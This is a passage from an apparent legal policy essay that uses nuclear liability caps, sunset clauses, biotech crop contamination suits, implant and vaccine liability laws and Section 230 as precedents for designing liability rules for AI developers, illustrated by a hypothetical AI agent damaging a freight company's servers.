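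The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 analysis, *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, used engineering studies of accident risk instead. It estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, or less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The CBO warned against treating the figure as precise, but even a subsidy ten times larger would be only about 1% of that cost.

Heyes takes the industry's lobbying for the subsidy as a sign that companies think it is large. But companies might also fight for a small subsidy, because they may care less about the average cost than about a small chance of ruin, particularly if no insurer will sell full cover at any price. The low estimates are therefore compatible with the industry's claim that it needs the cap, though they don't prove it.

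Heyes also rejects the Supreme Court's confidence in licensing, because regulators always leave operators some discretion over safety. Heyes accepts that helping an infant industry was a coherent reason for the cap in the 1950s, but argues that nuclear power was no longer an infant industry by 2002. If the government still wanted to support it, it could have given a cash grant, which would have left operators' incentive for safety intact.

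### Why the expiry dates didn't end the law

A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to assemble a majority to renew it, instead of requiring its opponents to win a vote to repeal it. Suppose society loses 40 if a mistaken law stays in force and 10, the unrecoverable loss k, if it ends. If the law is permanent and its supporters can block repeal 80% of the time, the expected loss is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34. With a sunset clause, the expected loss falls to 19 if supporters would win renewal only 30% of the time, but stays at 34 if they would win it 80% of the time.

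Supporters of Price-Anderson won every renewal, but sometimes only after the authority to cover new power reactors had lapsed. It lapsed in 1987–88, for six months in 2002–03, and for 19 months before August 2005. A lapse affected only new reactors, because each existing reactor keeps its cover for as long as it operates. Without that promise, a utility might not have invested in a plant designed to run for forty years.

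Other institutions adapted to the Act. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them, so ending it without a replacement could leave victims worse off. In 2008 the United States also ratified a treaty that requires a national compensation system for nuclear damage. Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that letting the Act expire without a similar replacement would be inconsistent with that ratification. This lock-in made renewal the sensible choice even for legislators who would not have passed the original law.

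The deadlines were still useful because they led to hearings and official reports and gave critics of the cap some leverage over its terms. The shared payments of 1975 and the tenfold increase of 1988 both came in renewal bills. In 2024, Congress removed most of that leverage by setting the next deadline four decades away.

A sunset clause should work better for AI than it did for reactors, because developers replace their models every year or two. A law could end liability protection for new models on a fixed date without undermining an investment meant to last forty years. But it would have to avoid promising to protect each model for as long as it is in use, or developers could keep old models in service to stay protected.

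### Timing a law that people prepare for

Temporary laws have another advantage if legislators learn from them. Fagan and Khan report that most research on the timing of laws treats people's reactions to a rule as information for the next round of lawmaking, which favours temporary or experimental rules. Their own model covers people preparing for a single coming law and leaves out later rounds.

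In the model, people's precautions determine what share of later crises the law prevents. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis before the law takes effect and a 20% chance afterwards, and that precautions allow the law to prevent half of the later risk. The total risk is 10% + 10% = 20%. If lawmakers delay, so that the chances are 20% before and 10% after, the total with the same precautions is 25%. If the delay also leads people to prepare less, and the law then prevents only 30% of the later risk, the total is 27%.

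When lawmakers can also choose how much protection the law provides, a longer delay requires stronger protection to keep people investing in precautions. But people also rely on that protection and take fewer precautions of their own. Price-Anderson raises a similar concern, since an operator whose liability is capped has less to gain from preventing the worst accidents.

The model covers starting dates, but the same reasoning suggests a problem with expiry dates. If a developer expects a liability statute to lapse next year, it has less reason to invest in safety systems that pay off only while the statute is in force. Legislators who want to use a sunset clause to learn about a rule need to keep the rule in force long enough for companies to take it seriously.

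### The "learning period" for human spaceflight

In the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration until December 2012 from issuing most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, so that companies could experiment and regulators could learn. The agency could still protect people on the ground, and it could restrict a design or practice that had caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss.

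Congress extended the ban to 2015, then to 2023 and, after a few short extensions, to January 2028. The extension to 2023 came a year after the SpaceShipTwo rocket plane broke up on a test flight, killing one of its pilots. Unlike Price-Anderson, the ban restricts safety rules and leaves liability to other laws, although passengers sign waivers and several states limit their claims.

The first two deadlines arrived before there was much evidence, because no company carried a paying passenger under an American licence until 2021. In the earlier test, q was close to zero for most of the period. Congress could have tied the end of the ban to evidence, for example by lifting it after 500 passenger flights or on a fixed date, whichever came first. A temporary AI law could use a similar trigger, such as a set number of reported accidents or court judgments.

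### Copying Price-Anderson for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version of the nuclear scheme for developers of the most advanced AI models. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit, and it would have to carry insurance. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes Price-Anderson as a model, but emphasises public backing for risks that private insurers struggle to price.

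Parts of this would help victims. If the break-in qualified as such an event, the freight company would not have to prove carelessness. Nor would it have to work out whether the developer or the retailer was responsible. Compulsory insurance would also help when the developer is judgment-proof, as it did for victims of drivers without money. If an AI system did $100 billion of harm, a developer worth $5 billion could pay at most $5 billion without insurance. With $15 billion of compulsory cover and a cap at the same level, victims would receive $15 billion.

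The limit is much harder to defend for a developer worth $1 trillion, which could pay the full $100 billion. The same cap would cost victims $85 billion and remove most of the developer's financial reason to prevent the accident. The Supreme Court's two answers to this objection in 1978 don't apply to AI in the United States. No federal agency licenses general-purpose models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and a developer whose agent wrecks other companies' servers may not have to clean up a ruined plant of its own, as a reactor operator would.

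Congress limited liability in 1957 because suppliers said they would not build reactors otherwise. AI developers have built and sold their models under ordinary tort law, so that reason for a cap does not currently apply to them. A cap could become necessary if courts began awarding damages that drove useful developers out of the market. Until then, a legislature worried about developers that cannot pay damages could require insurance and leave liability above the insured amount unlimited.

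## Biotechnology and medical implants: existing law first

Genetic engineering raised fears of catastrophe, as nuclear power had, but Congress neither capped liability for it nor created new liability. It left compensation to ordinary tort law, including in two large cases of crop contamination that came later. Congress intervened more directly in medicine, where lawsuits had led companies to stop supplying implant materials and vaccines.

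### Safety rules without a liability law

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that took a similar approach for the research it funded. It began relaxing them in 1978, as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

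The Asilomar conference dealt with laboratory precautions and gave nobody a right to compensation. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could already be liable if their organisms injured someone. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none. The safety rules therefore remained agency guidelines, which were easy to correct because the agency could loosen them without a vote in Congress.

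The White House took a similar approach to commercial products in its 1986 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework divided oversight among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), mostly under statutes they already administered, and contained no special liability rule. *Litigation and Regulatory Challenges to Innovation in Biotech Crops* (Redick, Galey and Feitshans, 2015) describes how, before the framework, opponents used an existing general environmental law to block the release of modified bacteria in the early 1980s until the government had reviewed the effects.

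### Germany's early strict liability

In 1989 an administrative court in the German state of Hesse blocked a Hoechst plant that was to make insulin with modified bacteria, ruling that no statute authorised this use of genetic engineering. The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 gave companies a legal basis to operate, but it also set safety rules and increased their liability by making it strict.

Under the Act, whoever runs a laboratory or field trial must pay if an organism's engineered properties kill or injure someone or damage property. If a modified organism caused the harm, the court presumes that its engineered properties were responsible. The victim can also demand information from the operator. Strict liability is capped at €85 million, originally 160 million marks, but a victim who can prove negligence may claim more. Makers of products approved for sale instead face ordinary product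 liability, without the usual defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

German courts have had little occasion to apply these rules, so it is hard to tell whether the rules made anyone more careful. German farmers grew very few genetically modified crops even before the government banned the main one in 2009. Strict liability may have contributed, but public opposition and slow European approvals would probably have kept planting low without it.

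### StarLink maize and economic loss

StarLink, a maize variety from Aventis, produced an insect-killing protein. The EPA thought the protein resembled known allergens, so in 1998 it allowed StarLink only for animal feed and industrial uses. Aventis had to make farmers agree in writing to leave 660 feet between StarLink and other maize and to keep the harvests apart. But maize pollen drifts a long way, and grain stores routinely mix crops from many farms. In September 2000 the campaign group Friends of the Earth reported finding StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled their products, and Japan and South Korea cut their imports of American maize.

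The farmers who sued had not knowingly planted StarLink. They lost money because the price of maize fell, by 7% according to Redick and colleagues. *Two Approaches to Measuring the Economic Impact of StarLink* estimated American producers' lost revenue at between $25 million and $290 million, after federal price support offset part of the fall.

Under the economic loss doctrine, tort law generally does not compensate people for purely financial losses. They must also have suffered an injury or damage to their property. In July 2002 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In Re StarLink Corn Products Liability Litigation* (2002), applied the doctrine according to where the contamination had happened:

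| Where StarLink entered the supply | Could the farmer sue in tort? |
|---|---|
| In seed the farmer bought | No, because the farmer could have bargained for protection from the seller |
| Through pollen from a neighbouring farm | Yes |
| In storage or transport, while the farmer still owned the maize | Yes |
| At a food manufacturer, after the farmer had sold the maize | No |

Suppose two farmers each expected to sell $200,000 of maize, and the price fell by 7%. Each lost $14,000, but if StarLink pollen had contaminated only one farmer's crop, only that farmer could sue. The rule limits the number of people who can claim when a single mistake disrupts a whole market, though it looks arbitrary.

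The court also held that federal pesticide law preempted claims that the EPA's label or its 660-foot buffer was inadequate. Farmers could still sue Aventis under state tort law for ignoring the EPA's conditions, but not for failing to take stricter precautions.

The ruling decided only which claims could proceed. The companies settled the farmers' class action in early 2003 for up to $110 million, before any jury heard it. Aventis had also begun a programme to test and buy back maize, estimated to cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

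### LibertyLink rice

In August 2006 Bayer, which had bought Aventis's crop business, disclosed that an experimental herbicide-resistant rice had entered the American food supply. This LibertyLink variety had never been sold commercially. The Department of Agriculture investigated for more than a year without establishing how the rice had escaped, and took no action against Bayer. *Bayer to pay $750M in genetic rice settlement* (Nuss, 2011) reported that nobody had linked the rice to any health problem. But European shops removed American rice from their shelves, and rice futures fell by nearly 14% (Endres and Johnson, 2011, *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*).

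More than 11,000 farmers, mills, exporters and dealers joined the federal litigation (Claims Journal, 2011). In October 2009 the judge let Missouri farmers go to trial on claims of negligence and interference with the use of their land. The judge rejected their argument that Bayer was automatically negligent because it had broken federal rules. The rules required developers to prevent an escape but did not specify how, so the judge found that they set no standard of care (Open Legal Blog Archive, *Partial Summary Judgment Granted in Genetically Modified Rice MDL*, 2009).

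A statute that only required AI developers to keep agents out of other people's systems might help the freight company just as little. A statute that required a specific test before release would give a court a definite rule to apply, but the test might soon be out of date.

Farmers won all six jury trials before the settlement. An Arkansas jury awarded $42 million in punitive damages, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in December 2011. In July 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to farmers who had planted long-grain rice between 2006 and 2010. Bayer could withdraw unless the growers of at least 85% of the acreage took part. To claim for market losses, a farmer needed only a government form showing the acreage planted, so the settlement paid farmers who could not have shown that their own crop was contaminated.

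Mills and dryers also brought claims, and in a later order in *In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that the economic loss doctrine did not bar them under the laws of Arkansas, Louisiana or Texas. Bayer's employees had testified that they knew the rice might escape and that Europe would not accept it. The court rejected compliance with industry standards as a complete defence, but left open whether some mills should recover less because they had certified their rice as free of modified varieties without testing it.

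Redick and colleagues put the total cost of the rice settlements at more than $1 billion. They think juries awarded inflated damages, given how little rice the United States exported to the European Union. Low exports to Europe are weak evidence of inflated damages, because a fall in the market price affects the whole crop, including rice sold at home.

In both episodes, the companies had released products that lacked full American approval. farmdoc daily (2015) pointed out that the episodes therefore left open how courts would treat a product that was legal in the United States but not abroad. Syngenta sold a maize variety with full American approval before China had approved it, and China began rejecting American shipments in 2013. Redick, Summerlin and Galey report in *Managing the Liability Risks of GMO Products* that a federal court found Syngenta owed a duty of care to others in the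 maize market, including those who had never bought its seed. American approval did not protect Syngenta, which later settled for $1.51 billion.

These cases suggest that the freight company could recover its lost sales along with the cost of its servers, if a court treats corrupted servers as damaged property. A shop that lost business because its deliveries stopped would be more like the farmer with clean maize, and its chances of recovering those losses would depend on the state.

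Existing law worked reasonably well for the farmers, although the rice settlement took almost five years. The farmers had advantages that many victims of AI will lack. A genetic test could identify the maker of the contaminant, a public market price showed the size of the loss, and the defendants could afford to pay. A business that loses money to an unidentified AI agent, for example, may not know whom to sue.

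### An international agreement

When countries adopted the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in modified organisms, in 2000, they postponed the question of liability. Ten years later they agreed on the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which took effect in March 2018 after 40 ratifications. It requires member countries to make the responsible company prevent, limit or repair significant damage to biodiversity from modified organisms that have crossed a border. For civil claims, each country may apply its existing law or write new rules.

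The required measures would have done little for the maize and rice farmers, because they had lost income but biodiversity had not been harmed, and the United States is not a party to the agreement anyway. The countries could agree on environmental repair because they left the harder question of civil compensation to national law. Even this limited agreement took effect more than six years after Bayer settled with the rice farmers.

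### Suppliers who stopped selling

Crop developers kept working during the contamination lawsuits. Medical implants are the better-documented case of litigation leading companies to leave a market. In the 1980s the American company Vitek was the leading maker of jaw-joint implants. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant.

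Galasso and Luo (2019) recount in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont would have had to supply 800 million implants at five cents each to take in that much revenue. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants.

Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In a January 1993 letter, which Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont told customers that it would phase out such sales within about a year. An industry survey found that about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

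Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a simple model. Let *l* be the supplier's expected liability cost per unit, on a scale where 1 is the most any implant maker would pay. The supplier's most profitable price is

p = (1 + l) / 2,

and it sells a quantity of 1 − p. Without liability, the price is 0.5 and the quantity is 0.5. If *l* is 0.4, the price rises to 0.7 and the quantity falls to 0.3. Once *l* reaches 1, no price is worthwhile and the supplier leaves. It loses little by leaving if it earns nearly all its money elsewhere.

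To measure the effect on invention, the researchers divided American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 narrow technical categories. They classed a category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants, and compared these categories with all the others. They left out jaw and breast implants, where patients' fears and direct lawsuits could have reduced invention anyway. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. From 1990, implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the comparison group, a fall of 36%.

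Other evidence suggests that the loss of suppliers was an important cause. Foreign implant companies, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States, reduced their patenting less than American ones did. Hospital data showed no significant drop in implant operations. Patenting in the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont, because the suppliers had much larger markets outside implants.

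### A narrow shield for material suppliers

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets a supplier of raw materials or parts have a claim dismissed early if it did not make or sell the implant and what it supplied met the agreed specifications. The implant's manufacturer remains liable. The Domestic Policy Council's *Statement of the President* (1998), a draft for the signing of the Act, noted that no supplier had ever been found liable. Suppliers had left the implant market because defending themselves could cost more than they earned from it, a problem that early dismissal could largely fix.

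Galasso and Luo find that American implant patenting recovered relative to other devices about four or five years after the Act. They treat this as suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant companies had also found new suppliers and offered them better protection against legal costs. Patenting did not rise above its earlier relative level, which suggests that companies had abandoned the missing inventions for good. Under the earlier test for waiting, this counts as a loss that repeal could not recover.

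Congress had good evidence of the problem well before 1998. DuPont's customers received its letter in 1993, and a Senate subcommittee heard from implant makers in May 1994. But filibusters blocked broader product liability bills in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed another in 1996. Congress might have helped implant makers sooner if it had separated their problem from the general fight over tort law.

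The study does not show that lawsuits made society worse off overall. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits, but they do not fully count the injuries that fewer or safer devices would have avoided. They also note that two earlier large studies, one of them their own, found that greater liability was associated on average with more research spending or more patents. Fear of lawsuits can encourage companies to invent safer products, as long as they can still get the materials.

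### How far the implant study applies to AI

Galasso and Luo expect the same problem when a large company supplies many industries, its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and neither side can easily predict the harm or write a contract to cover it. They name AI and robotics as likely examples. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses fits this description. If hospitals or small medical start-ups brought the developer little revenue and many lawsuits, it might refuse to serve them.

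The comparison is weaker in other respects. DuPont earned a negligible share of its revenue from implants, whereas selling access to models is the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies could leave a small, risky market, but they could hardly abandon AI agents. DuPont also sold a general-purpose material and did not help design the implant. An AI developer trains the model that decides how to get past the freight company's login page, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can often restrict dangerous uses.

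The 1998 Act is therefore a better precedent for protecting suppliers of chips or data storage than developers of models. It could also support protecting small contributors to open-source software that someone else builds into an agent. But Congress passed the Act only after suppliers had left the market and manufacturers had struggled to replace them. The study gives little support to general immunity for developers who are still selling their models widely.

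### Vaccines and a compensation fund

Vaccine makers had left their market for similar reasons, although unlike DuPont they made the product that patients said had injured them. In the early 1980s many parents came to believe that the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had damaged their children's brains. The Supreme Court later summarised the history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed nine suits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

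Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. Since 1988, families have had to apply to a federal compensation programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If a child suffers a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, the family must prove that the vaccine was the cause. A vaccine tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented pays for the awards, which have come to more than $5 billion. The Act caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000.

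A family that rejects the programme's decision can still sue, but only on limited grounds. In *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held that the Act bars all claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Lawsuits therefore produce less information about vaccine design than they otherwise might. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring doctors to report certain adverse events, and the FDA still has to license every vaccine.

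Society has a strong reason to protect the supply of vaccines, because they also protect people who never receive them. AI has wide benefits too, but a similar fund would be harder to run. Officials can count vaccine doses and list their known side effects, but they would struggle to decide what counts as one use of an AI agent, and a list of its typical injuries would soon be out of date. A fund could start with a narrow category, such as damage to computer systems whose owners had no contract with the developer. The freight company would be paid without proving carelessness, but would still have to show that an AI agent caused the damage.

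## Internet platforms: early immunity under Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services, is the clearest American case of a legislature acting early by granting immunity. Congress passed it in 1996, when the commercial internet was a few years old and courts had decided very few cases about it. A single ruling by a New York trial judge prompted the law. By contrast, Congress protected implant suppliers and vaccine makers only after lawsuits had driven companies out of those markets.

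### Bookshops and publishers

Defamation law treats publishers more strictly than distributors. A newspaper can be liable for a false and damaging claim in a reader's letter, because its editors chose to print it. A bookshop is liable for a claim in a book only if it knew about the claim or had reason to know.

CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville. An outside company wrote it and put it online without CompuServe seeing it first. The makers of a competing newsletter sued CompuServe over statements about them in Rumorville. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favour. The Digital Media Law Project quotes the court's finding that CompuServe had no more editorial control "than does a public library, book store, or newsstand".

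Prodigy, a rival, advertised itself as a family service. It issued content guidelines, used software to screen messages for offensive words, and appointed "board leaders" to enforce the rules. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the judge held that Prodigy was a publisher. The opinion, reproduced in Issues in Internet Law, cites newspaper articles in which a Prodigy executive promoted the company's editorial control. According to the Internet Library's summary, it made no difference that Prodigy's screening was far from comprehensive. The ruling therefore left a service that removed nothing safer from liability than one that removed some of the worst messages.

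The decision came from a trial-level court and had little authority. A commentary on the online archive ibiblio pointed out at the time that the ruling did not oblige every online service to edit every message. In a settlement soon afterwards, Stratton Oakmont dropped its claim and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to overturn the ruling, as RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) reported, but the judge let it stand.

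### What Congress enacted

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted an amendment to reverse the Prodigy decision. The House approved it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, ten weeks after the ruling, and it became law in February 1996.

Under Section 230's main provision, no online service or user may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A service is not protected for material it helped create or develop.

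Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. The immunity has no exception for state tort law, and the Act expressly preempts inconsistent state laws.

### Platforms that knew

In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The ad listed the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. The Internet Law Treatise's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* recounts that Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly over four days while abusive calls kept coming. He never learned who posted the messages, and he sued AOL for taking too long to remove them.

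Zeran argued that Congress had abolished only the liability of publishers, and that AOL, as a distributor like CompuServe, should still be liable once it had notice. Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). He treated distributors as one kind of publisher and warned that liability after notice would lead services to delete whatever anyone complained about.

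Suppose a service is liable for unlawful posts that it leaves up after a complaint. It receives ten complaints, one of which concerns a post that would cost it $5,000 in damages, and it cannot cheaply tell which. Leaving up any one of the ten posts has an expected cost of $500, so a service that earns a few cents from each will delete them all. Stratton Oakmont might have used such a rule to get accurate warnings about the firm removed, since its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

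The court also applied Section 230 to messages posted before the Act took effect, as the Digital Media Law Project notes. Zeran had sued afterward, and the court thought Congress had clearly barred such suits. So a person who might have had a valid claim in 1995 could no longer bring it a year later.

By 2010, courts across the country had consistently followed *Zeran*, according to Carome, Jain and Coleman (2010), of the law firm that defended AOL. Much of the immunity's breadth therefore came from judges. Congress had meant to reverse a ruling that punished moderation, and the Fourth Circuit then extended the protection to a company that allegedly knew about a harmful message and was slow to act.

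### Copyright law took a different course

Congress gave online services conditional protection from copyright liability in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A service that hosts users' files is protected if it doesn't know that the files infringe copyright, removes them promptly after a proper complaint, and meets other conditions, such as closing the accounts of repeat infringers. If the user objects, the service can restore the file unless the copyright owner sues. The table compares the rules for a service that hosts an unlawful post.

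| Rule | Before anyone complains | If it keeps the post after a valid complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor, as in *Cubby* | Liable only if it had reason to know | Can be liable |
| Publisher, as in *Stratton Oakmont* | Can be liable | Can be liable |
| Section 230 after *Zeran* | Not liable | Not liable |
| Copyright law of 1998 | Protected if it meets the conditions | Loses protection |

The copyright rule has produced some of the over-removal that Wilkinson predicted. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a large sample of mostly automated removal requests in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) and found that nearly a third were of questionable validity.

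Platforms could still grow under this rule, as YouTube did, although Viacom's copyright suit against it lasted seven years. The protection was worth less to smaller companies that couldn't afford to prove they met its conditions. The video site Veoh successfully defended itself against Universal Music, but went bankrupt in 2010 under the strain of the litigation.

### The evidence that immunity removed

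Lawrence Lessig's *The Path of Cyberlaw*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in May 1995, the month of the Prodigy ruling, argued that courts should develop internet law slowly, case by case. Judges were comparing online services to newspapers, bookshops and telephone companies before anyone had enough experience to know which comparison fitted. If they decided narrow questions first and waited to settle the large ones, they could abandon the comparisons that failed. Lessig was writing mainly about constitutional law, but tort law develops in much the same way.

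New York's courts eventually corrected the reasoning in the Prodigy case. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), a teenager sued after an impostor sent vulgar messages in his name. The state's highest court ruled for Prodigy under ordinary defamation law, partly by comparing the company to a telephone network, and found no need to apply Section 230. But the correction took four and a half years, and without Section 230, services might have avoided moderation during that time. Congress therefore had a fair reason not to wait.

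Congress could have solved that problem with a narrower statute providing that screening messages does not turn a distributor into a publisher, and left the rest of the law alone. Judges would then have had to decide what a service should do once it knows about a dangerous post, how quickly it must respond, and what precautions a large company can afford. Instead, after *Zeran*, judges usually dismissed such claims before discovery, so companies rarely had to produce their records of complaints and internal research. Judges seldom considered in their rulings what reasonable care by a platform would involve.

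Early immunity lowered the chance that Congress would find out whether it had made a mistake (q in the earlier test for waiting). An early liability statute could also have been a mistake, but its effects would have appeared in court records and in companies' complaints about the cost.

### Investment and speech

Anupam Chander's *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) credits Section 230 and other permissive American laws with much of the success of American internet companies. Chander argues that their European and Asian competitors faced stricter rules on liability, copyright and privacy. Jeff Kosseff's history of Section 230, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), also argues that sites built on users' contributions could not have developed in the same way without it. But Kosseff also writes at length about people whom the law left without a remedy.

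The argument about speech also applies to small services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Section 230* (2025) that the law lets people speak and organise online without great resources or technical skill, because it protects the services they use. Suppose a small forum earns $300,000 a year and faces two groundless suits. The forum would survive if each cost $50,000 to have dismissed at the start, but if each cost $400,000 to fight through discovery, it would rather delete the posts or close than fight.

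Researchers cannot easily measure how much the law contributed, because it applied to every state at once and left no comparison group within the United States. Chander compares countries, but Europe also had less venture capital and a market divided among many languages. In a 2017 study for the Internet Association, a trade group, the economist Christian Dippon estimated that weakening Section 230 and the copyright shield would eliminate 425,000 jobs and reduce output by $44 billion a year. His estimate depends on assumptions about how companies would respond.

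Better evidence comes from copyright. The economist Josh Lerner found in 2011 that venture investment in American cloud computing rose relative to Europe after a 2008 court ruling reduced the legal risk of storing recordings remotely. The finding supports the view that liability affects investment, but it doesn't show that platforms needed complete protection, since conditional protection would also have reduced their risk.

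### Harm that platforms did not pay for

In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), the law professor Danielle Citron and the legal writer Benjamin Wittes argue that courts extended Section 230 to companies that invited abuse or profited from it. One example is *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014). The operator of a gossip site had selected and published users' sexual rumours about a teacher, and had added comments. A jury awarded the teacher $338,000, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict because users had supplied the statements at issue.

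Matthew Herrick said a former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace for sex, and that Grindr did almost nothing in response to dozens of complaints. He claimed that the app was defective because it had no effective way to exclude an abusive user. Federal courts in New York dismissed most of the case in 2018 and 2019 without discovery, so nobody established what Grindr could have done or what it would have cost.

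Citron and Wittes would protect a platform only if it took reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its service. Courts would again have to ask whether a platform had acted reasonably, a question they stopped asking after *Zeran*. Much of the expense of litigation would also return, because a judge often can't decide whether a company's steps were reasonable without examining its records. This discovery would inform courts and legislators, but a small forum can't afford it. A rule that set lower requirements for small services, or stated in advance what they had to do, could reduce the conflict between getting information and limiting expense, but not remove it.

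Nobody has a good estimate of the total uncompensated harm. Many victims never sued because a lawyer told them they would lose, and courts rarely calculated the losses of those who did because they dismissed the cases early.

### The sex-trafficking exception

Congress has narrowed Section 230 significantly only once. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed claims by young women who said that traffickers had advertised them on the classified ad site Backpage when they were minors. Two years later, Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. The act permitted some civil claims and state prosecutions over trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website to promote prostitution.

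Prosecutors at first made little use of the new offence created by FOSTA. Federal authorities had relied on older criminal laws to seize Backpage five days before the president signed the act. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the new offence once and that no victim had yet received damages under the new provision. It also found that advertisers had moved to sites abroad, which made investigations harder.

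Websites reacted faster than prosecutors. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote. In Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf's 2020 survey of 98 sex workers, 72% reported less economic stability since the law and 34% reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and not random, so the figures can't establish the size of the effect, but they are consistent with sites withdrawing lawful services to avoid risk.

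Even trafficking victims have found the exception narrow. *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X* (Berg, 2025) reports on a suit by two boys who were 13 when traffickers exploited them. They said that Twitter, now X, refused to remove videos of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 barred their claim that Twitter had knowingly benefited from trafficking, despite the exception. It let them pursue ordinary tort claims for negligence and for a badly designed reporting system.

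### A law that is hard to replace

The Supreme Court first took up Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), 27 years after its enactment. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Court decided in a companion case that such allegations did not amount to aiding terrorism, so it sent *Gonzalez* back without ruling on Section 230.

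Lower courts then disagreed about recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after copying a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression and that Section 230 did not protect it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the plaintiff claimed that Facebook had recommended racist material to the gunman who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, and the Fourth Circuit took the opposite view. Whether Section 230 protects the same algorithm therefore depends on where a victim sues.

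Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed narrowing or repealing Section 230. A marked-up version of the statute from Senator Warner's office would remove protection for paid content and make a company prove that it qualifies for the remaining protection. In May 2024, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed ending Section 230 at the end of 2025 to force negotiations over a replacement, but no such law had passed by that date. Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced another repeal bill in December 2025, with a two-year delay. Courts were still applying Section 230 in August 2026.

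Industry lobbying explains part of this. Members of Congress also disagree about what to fix, since many Democrats think platforms remove too little content and many Republicans think they remove too much. Users have also come to rely on the law. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Bad Internet Bills* urges voters to oppose a sunset as a threat to free speech. Even children's safety bills, which have wide support, can stall. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure stood in the way of one such bill.

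This is lock-in, although people may also defend a rule because it works for them. Congress can't easily test a change, and the 2018 exception gave both sides reason to expect the worst from the next one.

### The trials over social media design

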